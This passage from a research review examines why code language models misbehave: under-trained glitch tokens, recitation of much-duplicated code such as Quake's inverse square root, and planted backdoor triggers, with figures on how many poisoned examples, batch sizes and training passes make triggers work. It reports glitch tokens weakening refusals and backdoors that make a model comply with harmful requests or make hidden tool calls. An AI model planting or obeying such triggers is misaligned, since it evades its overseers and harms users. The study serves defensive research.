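Chizhov and colleagues applied the first stage to three code models and classified the 2% of tokens that looked least trained. In the 3-billion-weight StarCoder2, 44% of these were variable or function names or parts of them. In Qwen2.5 Coder, only 0.1% were names, while 93% were words or characters in non-Latin scripts. In CodeGemma, about 1% were names and 61% were non-Latin text. StarCoder2's vocabulary is by far the smallest of the three and covers few non-Latin scripts. The team did not confirm these candidates by prompting, but the results suggest that the risk to ordinary identifiers varies considerably between code models.

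The problem persists in newer general models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested the whole vocabulary of ten models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7. Each model had to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and a token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this standard, 12 to 20% of each vocabulary consisted of glitch tokens. A model can know a token well and still miscount its letters, so these figures don't show that the problem has grown since 2024.

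The same text can usually be split into tokens in more than one way, for instance as two shorter tokens instead of one. For each glitch token, they searched for an alternative sequence that the model handled well and substituted it, without changing the text or the weights. This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average, and 82% of those that the models had failed to repeat. In the three models where they tried it, splitting each token into the two parts from which BPE had built it repaired 38 to 44%. Many of the failures therefore depend on the particular token and not on the string it stands for.

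In one example from Tang and colleagues, a model describes an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when asked about `fortawesome`, which is a single token. Tang and colleagues also had five models complete code identifiers that contained glitch tokens. The models got 52.6% right with the original tokens and 68.3% with substitutes. Nearly a third still failed with the substitutes, so some of these names are evidently hard however the tokeniser splits them.

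### How far does "backdoor-like" fit?

An under-trained token has some of Tao and colleagues' four properties. The model works normally without it, renaming a variable to it doesn't change what a program does, and the token can disrupt many different inputs. But it usually doesn't produce a particular wrong answer that an attacker could count on.

A model that has learned an association with a token, such as the one between `filename` and files, responds to that token consistently. The GPT-3 model had learned no consistent response to `StreamerBot`, and the same request to repeat it sometimes produced an insult and sometimes an evasion. Martin Fell, who looked for such tokens in later OpenAI models, reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seem to read `ForCanBeConverted` as an ordinary word that changes with the context. Similarly, the attacks in Malware Makeover often made binary analysers fail,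 but seldom in the way the attacker chose.

A model can, however, respond consistently to a rare token even though probably nothing in its training data taught it that response. According to the discussion thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one GPT-3.5 model reliably answered "distribute" when asked to repeat `SolidGoldMagikarp`, while a related model reliably answered "disperse". These were all requests to repeat the token, so they don't show that it would shift other outputs in a consistent direction.

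Disruption can also seem to push a model toward a particular behaviour when it weakens one strong habit. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. With substitute tokens for the same text, the share fell to 6.1%. Anything that interferes with a trained refusal makes unsafe answers more likely, so the tokens can have this effect without carrying a meaning such as "comply".

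Something similar could happen in a classifier with two labels. The classifier must choose a label even when a token's vector is meaningless, and if the token leads to the same label in most functions, it is a trigger. This might partly explain why `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` works on CodeBERT's defect detector, since `Choice` never occurs in the fine-tuning data. But `Choice` is a common English word that very probably appeared in CodeBERT's pre-training data, so it may not be under-trained, even though fine-tuning included no examples of how it relates to defects. Land and Bartolo's indicators could test this by showing whether its vector resembles those of unused tokens.

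A flaw in StarCoder2's tokeniser fits the word "backdoor" better. Land and Bartolo found that the model's vocabulary lacks the byte 0xF1, and that the tokeniser replaces this byte with the end-of-document marker. The model presumably knows that marker well from training, so it would read a rare byte as a familiar signal that the document has ended. Changing the training data would not fix this, because the fault is in the tokeniser.

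### Data and procedure act together

Some under-trained tokens, such as the fragment `OOLEAN`, are by-products of BPE and can appear whatever data the model learns from. Others arise because a string is much more common in the tokeniser's sample than in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo's results allow a rough check of how much this mismatch matters, because several developers reused existing tokenisers:

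| Tokeniser | Model | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | 10 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia | 14 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 178 / 993 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX trained its tokeniser and the model on the same dataset, and the model has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokeniser but was trained on different data, and it has many more. Land and Bartolo conclude that, apart from a large vocabulary, the most salient factor behind under-trained tokens is a mismatch between the tokeniser's training data and the model's. The comparison supports them, but the two models also differ in other ways, including how their developers applied weight decay.

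Chizhov and colleagues provide a retraining test. They kept the dataset and the training settings, changed only the rule by which BPE chooses the next merge, and trained a model with 100 million weights for each version. Ordinary BPE goes by the number of occurrences, F. The new rules also take account of R, the number of repositories that contain the pair, and L, the number of programming languages. They then prompted each model with the 646 tokens that looked least trained:

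| Score for choosing the next merge | Tokens confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|
| F (ordinary BPE) | 640 |
| F · L | 151 |
| F · log R | 72 |
| F · log R · L | 44 |

A pair found in only one repository scores zero under the last two rules, however often it occurs there, because log 1 is 0. Names from single projects largely disappeared, and most of the remaining tokens were fragments such as `OOLEAN`. Compression of unseen code also improved slightly, so the discarded tokens had been of little use.

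With ordinary BPE, nearly every token tested failed, so the true number may well be above 640. Models this small might fail the check more easily than large ones, but that can't explain the difference between these models. *MUTANT* (2025) reports a similar result for Indian languages, where two tokenisers built from the same corpus left 1-billion-weight models with very different numbers of likely glitch tokens. So the way engineers build the vocabulary affects how many glitch tokens a model has, even when the data stay the same.

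The training of the model itself seems to matter too. Of 5,117 tokens tested in each of two Gemma models with the same tokeniser, 3,161 failed in the smaller model and 800 in the larger. The difference could be due to the size of the model or the amount of training. Weight decay determines the final length of an unused input vector, but that is not the same as making the output more erratic. Land and Bartolo suspect that how developers apply weight decay affects the severity of the problem, though they knew of no systematic test of this in recent models.

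## Duplicated code and prompts that call up memorised text

Code models can also misbehave because they have seen a text very often. GitHub released a trial version of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, in late June 2021, according to Hackaday's *GitHub Copilot and the unfulfilled promises of an artificial intelligence future* (2021). Programmers soon found that a short opening could make it write out the fast inverse square root function from the video game Quake III. It also reproduced the original comments, as a commenter recalls in the forum thread *you literally have access to all the code in the world*. The function estimates 1/√x by an obscure trick. Durian Software's *How to write your next math function* prints its text, which includes the constant `0x5f3759df` and the comment "evil floating point bit level hacking". Copilot is very unlikely to have produced both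 without having memorised them.

The opening of a much-copied piece of code can act like a trigger because it calls up one fixed continuation, whatever the user wanted. For example, someone who types `float Q_rsqrt(` may want a slower but exact version, or code that doesn't fall under Quake's licence.

The usual training objective encourages models to memorise duplicated text. Suppose a prefix occurs n times in the training data, and the same token follows it m times. The loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of m/n. If hundreds of projects have copied a passage unchanged, m/n is close to 1 at every position. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of writing the next 50 tokens exactly. At 0.9 per token, the chance is only 0.5%. But with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, a model that gives each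 correct token a probability of just 0.6 would still reproduce the whole passage.

GitHub (2021) counted how often Copilot recited training code in an internal trial, in which nearly 300 employees received 453,780 Python suggestions. An engineer kept the suggestions that shared a sequence of at least 60 words and symbols with the training code, then discarded repeats and standard material such as lists of prime numbers. That left 41 recitations, or about one for every ten weeks in which an employee used Copilot for Python. Every recited passage occurred in at least 10 training files, and 35 of the 41 occurred in more than 100. In one case Copilot began an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared more than 700,000 times during training.

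These counts suggest that having more copies makes recitation more likely, but they show only an association. They don't show how many other passages with 100 copies Copilot could have recited but didn't.

### How code gets copied, and how to find the copies

Developers fork projects (copy a whole repository to change it) and keep copies of other people's libraries inside their own projects. They also paste the same licence at the top of each file and start new projects from templates. Software tools generate many almost identical files.

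In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) searched ten datasets for duplicates. Duplicates made up 4.7% to 68.7% of the files, depending on the dataset, although the datasets' creators had already tried to remove exact copies. In a JavaScript collection, most of the near-copies were different versions of the same file, or configuration files with different settings. In a C# collection, many were generated files.

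Exact copies are fairly easy to find. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) joins all the documents into one long string and sorts every position in it by the text that follows. Copies of a passage end up next to each other in the sorted list, so one pass through it finds them all. The method removes repeated passages of 50 tokens or more.

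Near-copies require a measure of similarity. The usual one is the Jaccard index, the number of elements two sets share divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Allamanis computes J from the identifiers and literals (fixed values such as numbers and quoted text) in each file. Two files are duplicates if J is at least 0.8 when each distinct item counts once, and at least 0.7 when every occurrence counts.

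Renaming variables can hide a copy from the method without changing how the program behaves. In an invented example, a file has 24 distinct items that occur 60 times in total, and a programmer copies it and renames two variables that together occur 5 times. The files share 22 of 26 distinct items, so J is 0.85. Counting repeats, they share 55 of 65, which is also 0.85, and the method flags the pair. If the two variables had occurred 12 times, the second figure would be 48/72, or 0.67, and the method would miss the copy. It would also miss the copy if the programmer had renamed three variables, because the first figure would be 21/27, or 0.78.

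Comparing every pair of documents takes too long for a web-sized dataset, so Lee and colleagues estimate J with an algorithm called MinHash. It assigns an effectively random number to every five-token sequence in a document and records the smallest. Each sequence in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so two documents get the same minimum with probability J. The researchers use 9,000 such minima per document, in 450 groups of 20, and shortlist a pair if at least one group matches completely. The probability of that is

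P = 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This comes to 99.5% for a J of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and 0.04% for 0.5. A slower comparison then checks the shortlisted pairs.

### Copies, model size and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how often a model continues its training text word for word. They call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a k-token prefix p followed by s, and the model outputs s when given p, using greedy decoding. They mainly tested the four GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of books, web pages and code.

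The team chose passages that occurred between 2 and about 900 times. They gave each model everything except the last 50 tokens, and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly. The success rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of three quantities:

- Number of copies: the models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, but often completed those with hundreds.
- Model size: a model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
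- Prompt length: the largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

One passage from the Linux kernel contains the start of a function called `crypto_register_template`. Only the largest model continued it correctly, while the next largest wrote plausible but incorrect kernel code.

A correct continuation doesn't prove that the model memorised the passage, because some text is easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues therefore gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that claims of memorisation need a comparison with similar text from outside the training set. When the prompt already contains the text, capable models copy unseen passages about as often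 as training passages.

The GPT-2 comparison is evidence of memorisation, but the effect of the number of copies is harder to isolate, because much-copied passages also differ from others in content. In tests on T5, another family of models, passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to complete than those with 159 to 196. The first group consisted mainly of whitespace.

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured how often training sequences reappeared in text that models generated freely. A sequence with 10 copies in the training data reappeared about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy, compared with 10 times as often if the models had reproduced the frequencies in their data. Popular boilerplate can therefore appear in a model's output far more often than its share of the training data would suggest.

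### Retraining without the duplicates

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of duplicates by retraining. They trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the web-text dataset C4 and two on deduplicated versions of it. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. These were the shares of tokens that belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data:

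| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of six to fourteen. The team trained only one model of this size on each dataset, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller amount of data can't easily explain it either, since removing repeated passages took out only about 7% of C4's tokens. The models trained on deduplicated data also predicted new text about as well as the model trained on the original data, or better.

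Deduplication left some memorisation in place. Carlini and colleagues tested the same models on passages that the original C4 contained several times. Deduplication reduced exact completions from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies, but did not help for passages with more than about 100. Carlini and colleagues suspect that it had missed many near-copies of those passages.

This evidence is indirect for code, because C4's creators had filtered out code. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, says it is uncertain whether duplication affects code and prose differently. It would be surprising if duplication had no effect in code, but the tenfold reduction may not carry over.

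### Near-copies and newer code models

The results from 2021 and 2022 come from models much weaker than today's. Later work has focused on near-copies, which matter a lot for code because programmers often rename or rearrange what they copy.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested near-copies by inserting them into training data. They generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each, added ten versions of each passage to a public-domain book, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books. They measured how well the model's loss separated these passages from 100 similar ones left out of training. The score is the probability that the loss ranks a randomly chosen training passage as more likely to have been trained on than one left out, so 0.5 is chance.

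| Versions in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy only | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |

Relative to a single copy, the versions with four changes kept about 90% of the effect of exact copies (0.28 out of 0.31). Four evenly spaced changes are enough to get past a filter that removes repeated passages of 50 tokens. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), near-copies with 10% of their text changed kept 60 to 80% of the effect.

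Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) find in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning but different wording, such as translations, act more like exact copies as models become more capable. If so, a duplicate filter that was adequate for an older code model may be too weak for a newer one.

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of memory in four open models. They gave each model the first line of a function from its training data, with up to 250 tokens of context, and compared its completion with the original. They also gave the same prompt to a reference model, usually a copy of the same model saved before it trained on this code. A function counted as memorised only if the tested model reproduced it and the reference model did not.

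Measured by textual overlap, the models had memorised 0.3 to 1.0% of the functions. A coding agent also ran each original function and the model's completion on about ten inputs and compared what they did. A further 0.3 to 3.4% of the functions had different text but behaved the same on at least 80% of the inputs. In one case, OLMo-3-32B completely restructured a function but reproduced its hard-coded values for particular cities.

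The team then counted near-copies of the Python functions in part of OLMo-3's training data:

| OLMo-3-32B's completion | Average textual near-copies | Average near-copies in meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| Same behaviour, different text | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

Meeus and colleagues recommend removing functions with the same meaning as well as those with similar text. This is reasonable, but the table doesn't show that the near-copies caused the behaviour. The table includes functions that the reference model could also reproduce, and a routine function may have many near-copies because most programmers, and most models, would write it the same way.

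The main rates have a similar weakness. The later model had trained on much more than the tested functions, so, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge, it may have solved some of them through better programming ability. Hard-coded values are stronger evidence of memorisation, because a model can't use programming skill to work out which number someone assigned to a city.

Duplication greatly increases the chance of memorisation, but code models also memorise some text that isn't widely copied. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) finds that they often reproduce licences, but also documentation, data structures and even unique snippets.

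### What the training procedure contributes

A second pass through the data shows the model every passage again, which is a little like doubling the number of copies. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes made a small model regenerate training sequences about three times as often, however many copies there were. Their other result implies that copies have a stronger effect. If regeneration grows as the cube of the number of copies (10³ = 1,000), doubling one passage's copies would make the model regenerate it about eight times as often. This comparison is rough, but a difference would make sense, because an extra copy raises one passage's share of the data and an extra pass does not.

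Lee and colleagues found less consistent effects from a second pass over the training data, which increased copying by 40% and 22% in the two models trained on deduplicated data but reduced it in the model trained on the original data. Each model had only one training run, so these smaller changes may be due to chance. The effect of an extra pass may also depend on how much duplication the data contain.

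Other choices in training matter too:

- Learning rate: Shilov and colleagues found that the amount of memorisation after a fixed number of steps depended heavily on it.
- Objective: Carlini and colleagues found that a T5 model with 3 billion weights, which learned to fill in gaps, memorised 3.5% of passages with 100 copies. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, which learned to predict the next token, memorised 53.6%. But the two models also had different training data and needed different tests.
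- Vocabulary: the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* reports that models with larger BPE vocabularies memorised more sequences.
- Later fine-tuning: Meeus and colleagues suppressed some memorised functions by training the model to prefer rewritten versions, at some cost to its general ability to write code.

The order of the data may also affect memorisation, since later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Meeus and colleagues tested code from a late stage of training and leave open when in training a model is most likely to memorise code.

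### Stronger evidence, weaker resemblance

The causal evidence is stronger for duplication than for names such as `filename`. Lee and colleagues removed duplicates, retrained, and found less copying. Shilov and colleagues added copies and found more memorisation, using similar passages left out of training as a control. Nobody has run a comparable test for `filename`. Memorised output is also easier to connect to the training data because it matches text in the training set, whereas a label such as "sound" could have many sources.

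Yet memorised text is less like a backdoor than those triggers, because a memorised prefix usually brings back only its own continuation, whereas a planted trigger pushes many different inputs towards one answer. The continuation may also be what the user wanted. Longer prompts make exact recall more likely, but they are less reusable as triggers, since few programmers will type the same 450 tokens by chance.

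Memorised text most resembles a backdoor when a short, generic opening produces the same text in many projects. Copilot comes close to this when it suggests a licence in an empty file, but GitHub found that most recitations occurred in files with little context. A clearer test would insert `float Q_rsqrt(` into 200 unrelated programs that call for different code. The opening would be a trigger in the full sense if the Quake function appeared in most of them, whereas a function that appeared only in nearly empty files would suggest that Copilot was merely reproducing familiar text for lack of context.

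## Planted triggers as controlled experiments on data and training

Shilov and colleagues could measure the effect of near-copies because they had put the copies into the training data themselves. Researchers can study triggers the same way. When they plant a trigger, they know what it is and decide how many training examples contain it, so they don't have to search for it afterwards the way Chen and colleagues did. They can then change the number of examples or a training setting, retrain the model and measure the same trigger again. Most of these researchers want to know how easily an attacker could succeed, but each of their runs is also a retraining test.

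### Nine factors in models that summarise code

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, varied nine factors in the data, the training and how the trained model generates output. They fine-tuned CodeT5, its successor CodeT5+ and the similar model PLBART to write comments for Java functions from CodeSearchNet. In a few of the training functions (the planted examples), they added a trigger that doesn't affect what the program does and replaced the comment with a fixed, unrelated sentence. They counted the trigger as successful only if the model later wrote exactly that sentence. An ordinary model would almost never write it by chance, so these success rates don't have the baseline problem of the defect detectors, which choose between only two labels.

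The usual training set had 10,000 functions. A single planted example had no effect. With ten, most triggers worked more than 80% of the time, and nearly all of this rise came between three and nine examples. With more than 50, every trigger worked at least 95% of the time. The models rarely wrote the sentence when the trigger was absent. When planted examples made up less than 1% of the data, CodeT5 wrote it for fewer than 0.2% of ordinary functions.

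The team then kept the number of planted examples at 20 and enlarged the dataset. These were the success rates with 300,000 functions and with the full training set of 454,451:

| Trigger | CodeT5, 300,000 | CodeT5, full set | CodeT5+, 300,000 | CodeT5+, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same line every time | 82.9% | 2.2% | 61.1% | 2.9% |
| A line that varies within a fixed pattern | 51.8% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 0.2% |
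| A line written by a language model | under 2% | 0% | 49.4% | 0.02% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that 20 examples in the full set can introduce a backdoor. They are right, because even a 2% success rate is far above chance here, but these triggers are weak. The results don't fit a simple rule about either the number of examples or their share. One example in 10,000 had no effect, while the same share of a larger dataset, 20 in 200,000, produced working triggers in CodeT5 and CodeT5+, so the number matters. But expanding the 300,000-function dataset by about half with ordinary data nearly eliminated most of the triggers. In datasets of 100,000 functions or more, 20 examples had no effect on PLBART, although eight in 10,000 had given the unchanging line a success rate of 89%.

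Chance probably accounts for some of this. The patterned trigger on CodeT5 dropped to about 10% with 250,000 functions but returned to 52% with 300,000, which dilution can't explain. Any single figure in the table is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Triggers worked best when they were the same line every time, and worst when a language model wrote a different line each time. Longer triggers worked better than short ones. With five planted examples, CodeT5+ responded to triggers with one to five extra tokens 2.4% of the time on average, and to those with six to ten extra tokens 29.6% of the time.

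To test the effect of rarity, the team built 96 triggers that differed in one word, which occurred in 0.1% to 1% of the training functions. Rarer words tended to work better, but the correlations between frequency and success were modest: −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ (which could be chance) and −0.40 for PLBART. Frequency therefore accounted for about 5%, 1% and 16% of the variation in success. Words that never occurred in the ordinary functions had a clearer effect, beating the average in 17 of 18 tests, probably because such a word in training was always followed by the planted sentence.

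### Batch size and number of passes

Two of the nine factors are part of the training procedure, and both had large effects when there were few planted examples. With ten planted examples among 10,000, the average success rate fell from over 80% with a batch size of 1 to under 5% with 32. Wang and colleagues explain that the ordinary functions in a larger batch dilute the contribution of a planted one.

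Larger batches also mean fewer updates. Ten passes through 10,000 functions take 100,000 updates with a batch size of 1 but only about 3,130 with a batch size of 32. PLBART had evidently not learned its task after so few updates, because its score for overlap with human-written comments was 2.7 instead of about 18. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ still scored above 17, down from about 19, so their loss of the trigger was not just part of a general failure to learn.

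Tao and colleagues saw the opposite effect in their image model, where smaller batches weakened natural triggers. Small batches may help a model learn from a few unusual examples without strengthening its reliance on features found throughout the dataset.

The number of passes had a less regular effect. With five planted examples, CodeT5 and PLBART hardly ever responded to the trigger during the first three passes, then began to. CodeT5+ responded to the unchanging line more than 90% of the time after four passes, but only about 25% of the time after ten. The team suspects that the model had by then memorised the five functions whole and so no longer recognised the trigger in other code. With 500 planted examples, one pass was enough for a success rate above 99%. The effect of the procedure therefore depended on the data, as it did with the invented `scratch` trigger.

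The remaining factors change only how the finished model picks its words. A higher temperature makes less probable words more likely. Raising it from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved the success rate of two triggers that CodeT5 had learned from five examples. With 50 examples or more, no trigger's success rate fell below 94%. The weights were the same at every temperature, so a weakly learned trigger can look stronger or weaker depending on the temperature used to test it.

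### Triggers in comments and in code structure

A preprint from July 2026 compares eight triggers in CodeGen-350M, a small model that writes Python. The experimenters trained 61 variants with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights W fixed and learns two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. Three of the triggers were comments that a developer might leave in real code. The other five changed the code's structure, for example by renaming a variable or writing a number as a sum.

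| Planted share of the data | Three comments together | Five structural triggers together | One structural trigger at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82.8% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 90.7% | 31.0% | 52.1% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 71.2% | 83.1% |

Triggers that shared a model also split the planted examples between them, so the first two columns are not directly comparable. The third column allows a comparison despite this, and the model learned the comments far more easily than a structural trigger. At 1%, each comment had at most 59 examples and worked about 83% of the time, while a structural trigger with all 177 examples to itself worked about 4% of the time.

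The model also distinguished between the comment triggers: each comment produced its own planted code 89.3% of the time and that of another comment only 0.3% of the time. For the structural triggers, the figures were 29.2% and 23.4%. Even models trained on one structural trigger often responded to the others, and the preprint infers that they had learned to react to unusual-looking code in general. That may be partly right, but the model with all five triggers also produced planted code for 17.5% of ordinary functions, so some of these responses need no trigger.

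The preprint treats function renaming as an exception because a model trained on that trigger almost never responded to the others. But in the same test, the model responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time, compared with 55.5% elsewhere in the preprint. It had barely learned its own trigger, so the test can't show that it was selective.

Raising the batch size from 4 to 32 lowered the success rate of comment triggers from 82% to 68% when 1% of the data carried a trigger, but made no difference at 5%. This is consistent with the pattern in CodeT5 and related models. Models trained with a single comment as the trigger also responded to a paraphrase of it between 14.5% and 22% of the time. If natural associations also extend to paraphrases, counting one exact token in the training data will miss some of the examples from which the model learned them.

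These results all come from one small model with one random seed, and the preprint doesn't claim that the difference between the two kinds of trigger holds for larger models.

### Number of examples against share of the data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained general language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They planted documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The trigger failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, in three runs each.

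The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is:

- 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model, or one token in about 29,000
- 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest, or one token in about 619,000

The share fell by a factor of 22, but the trigger worked about as well. Larger models learn more from each example, but that probably isn't the only reason the trigger kept working, because Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the data for the two smaller models and saw little difference. They also saw little difference when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and increased the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

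A simple calculation suggests why. Let k be the number of planted examples in a dataset of N, B the batch size, E the number of passes, η the learning rate and g the average gradient from a planted example. With the plainest kind of optimiser, the planted examples together move the weights by roughly

(ηEk / B) · g

N does not appear in this expression. More ordinary data means more updates between planted examples, but those updates mostly leave the link intact if the trigger never occurs in the ordinary data. The batch size B does appear, which is consistent with triggers being weaker at large batch sizes. This is only a sketch, because optimisers such as AdamW rescale each update.

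It also doesn't account for g shrinking as the model learns. Planted examples in the same batch all update the same starting weights, so some of their effect is redundant. That may be why Souly and colleagues needed more examples when they put many in each batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted data, but leave this for others to test.

The argument fails if the trigger is also common in ordinary data. Suppose that a name occurs in a fraction f of the ordinary examples, and that the target answer never follows it there. A model that went by the name alone would minimise its loss by giving the target a probability of

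k / (k + fN)

If f is zero, this share is 100% however large N is. With 250 planted examples and a variable name that appears in one ordinary function in 1,000, it is 71% for a dataset of 100,000 functions and 2.4% for one of 10 million. A near-constant number of planted examples can therefore be enough when the trigger is a phrase that hardly anyone writes, but not when it is a common variable name.

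The number of planted examples needed also varies with the behaviour. For a trigger that makes a model agree to harmful requests, *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold between 20 and 50 planted examples, with fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of two sizes. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs in which Qwen3-4B was trained to make hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples reached a success rate of 90%, even when they made up 49% of the data. The ordinary examples in these runs instead kept the model from making the calls when the trigger was absent.

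Later training can also remove the effect of a small share of poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), triggers planted with shares of 0.01% and 0.0005% worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later training stages, with one run at each share. The triggers that Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training did not persist through later training either.

The choice of model also affects whether a planted trigger works. *ToxScreen* (2026) finds that triggers for a wrong classification worked almost perfectly in models with 1 and 4 billion weights but only 2 to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet triggers that remove refusals were easiest to plant in that model. Success did not rise or fall steadily with model size. This resembles the tenfold difference between the three defect detectors, which had also learned from the same data.

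### Natural associations are noisier and have competition

Planted triggers are unusually easy to learn because each one always appears with the same answer, and nothing else in the input predicts that answer. Natural associations are harder to learn because they have exceptions and the rest of the code often predicts the answer too.

The competition matters because the push towards the right answer in each update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that answer. For an unrelated planted sentence, p starts near zero, so the push is close to its maximum. Suppose instead that a function reads a file, contains the name `filename`, and has a comment that mentions a file. If the model can already predict "file" from the rest of the code with a probability of 0.9, the push is only about a tenth of the maximum, and the name shares it with every other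 feature of the function. One planted example may therefore teach a model as much about its trigger as ten or more natural examples teach it about a name like `filename`.

Natural examples, however, can be plentiful. Chen and colleagues counted `filename` in 9,218 of the Python functions from CodeSearchNet, or 3.66%. If someone added 250 functions in which the name appeared with something else, they would make up less than 3% of the functions containing it. The planted-trigger results are therefore weak evidence of how many examples it would take to create or remove a link involving such a common name.

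Competition should be weakest where the proper cues are hardest to learn. A defect detector that is right about 60% of the time gives many correct labels a probability not far above one half, so training keeps making large updates, and these can strengthen the model's reliance on any name that helps predict the label. This might be one reason natural triggers were strongest in defect detection, though it doesn't explain the differences between the detectors.

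`Operation` is an unlikely source of the trigger `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, because it occurs in only seven functions of the defect-detection data. Most planted triggers in code summarisation worked with between three and nine examples, but those models were trained with a batch size of 1. CodeBERT's detector was trained with a batch size of 32, at which even ten perfectly consistent examples were rarely enough to plant a trigger. The comparison is inexact because the tasks and models differ.

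If a few examples did cause a natural trigger, they would be hard to find. Wang and colleagues tried a common filter that flags outliers in a model's internal representations, and it missed all eight planted examples among 10,000 functions and all 20 among 300,000. So the data may still be the cause even when such a filter flags nothing.

### Differences inside the model

The contrast between planted and natural triggers also appears inside CodeBERT, where a planted trigger moves a function's representation abruptly and a natural one gradually. These are Chen and colleagues' average distances for 1,000 functions from the defect-detection data, at four of the model's 12 layers:

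| Trigger | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.34 | 1.08 | 6.66 | 7.82 |
| Natural | 0.97 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 2.82 |

Through layer 7, the natural trigger moved the representation farther than the planted one did, possibly because it was a longer string and changed more of the input. The planted trigger's effect jumped at layer 8, as one would expect if fine-tuning had given the later layers a separate response to that particular name. By the last layer, the planted trigger had moved the representation nearly three times as far as the natural one.

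These averages are hard to compare because the planted trigger changed almost every answer and the natural ones changed far fewer. If a trigger moved 36% of the functions by 7.82 units and the rest not at all, the average would also be 2.82. The lack of a separate cluster for the natural trigger counts against this explanation. But Chen and colleagues don't report the distances separately for functions whose label changed, and they measured the two kinds of trigger in two different models. Testing a random name of the same length in each model would have shown how much of the movement any renaming causes.

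The difference might come from how consistent the planted examples are rather than from the planting itself. An experiment could test this by planting a name that appears with the target label in 100%, 80% or 60% of its occurrences, and only in functions whose code also supports that label. Khaddaj and colleagues ran a similar test for images, using hats on correctly labelled cat pictures. For code, Hussain and colleagues propose a related idea, "partial triggers", where some training examples contain only a piece of the trigger. They expect these to work nearly as well as full triggers, because some code models are barely affected when a statement is missing.

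*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) offers a way to compare the versions by measuring how fast the loss on triggered examples falls as a model gradually learns them. A steeper fall means the trigger has a stronger influence on the model. If the jump at layer 8 disappeared as the name became less reliable, a natural trigger would look like a weakly taught version of a planted one. If it remained, the two would probably work differently, and results from planted triggers would be a poor guide to natural ones.

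## Misbehaviour tied to context after training on insecure code or test cheating

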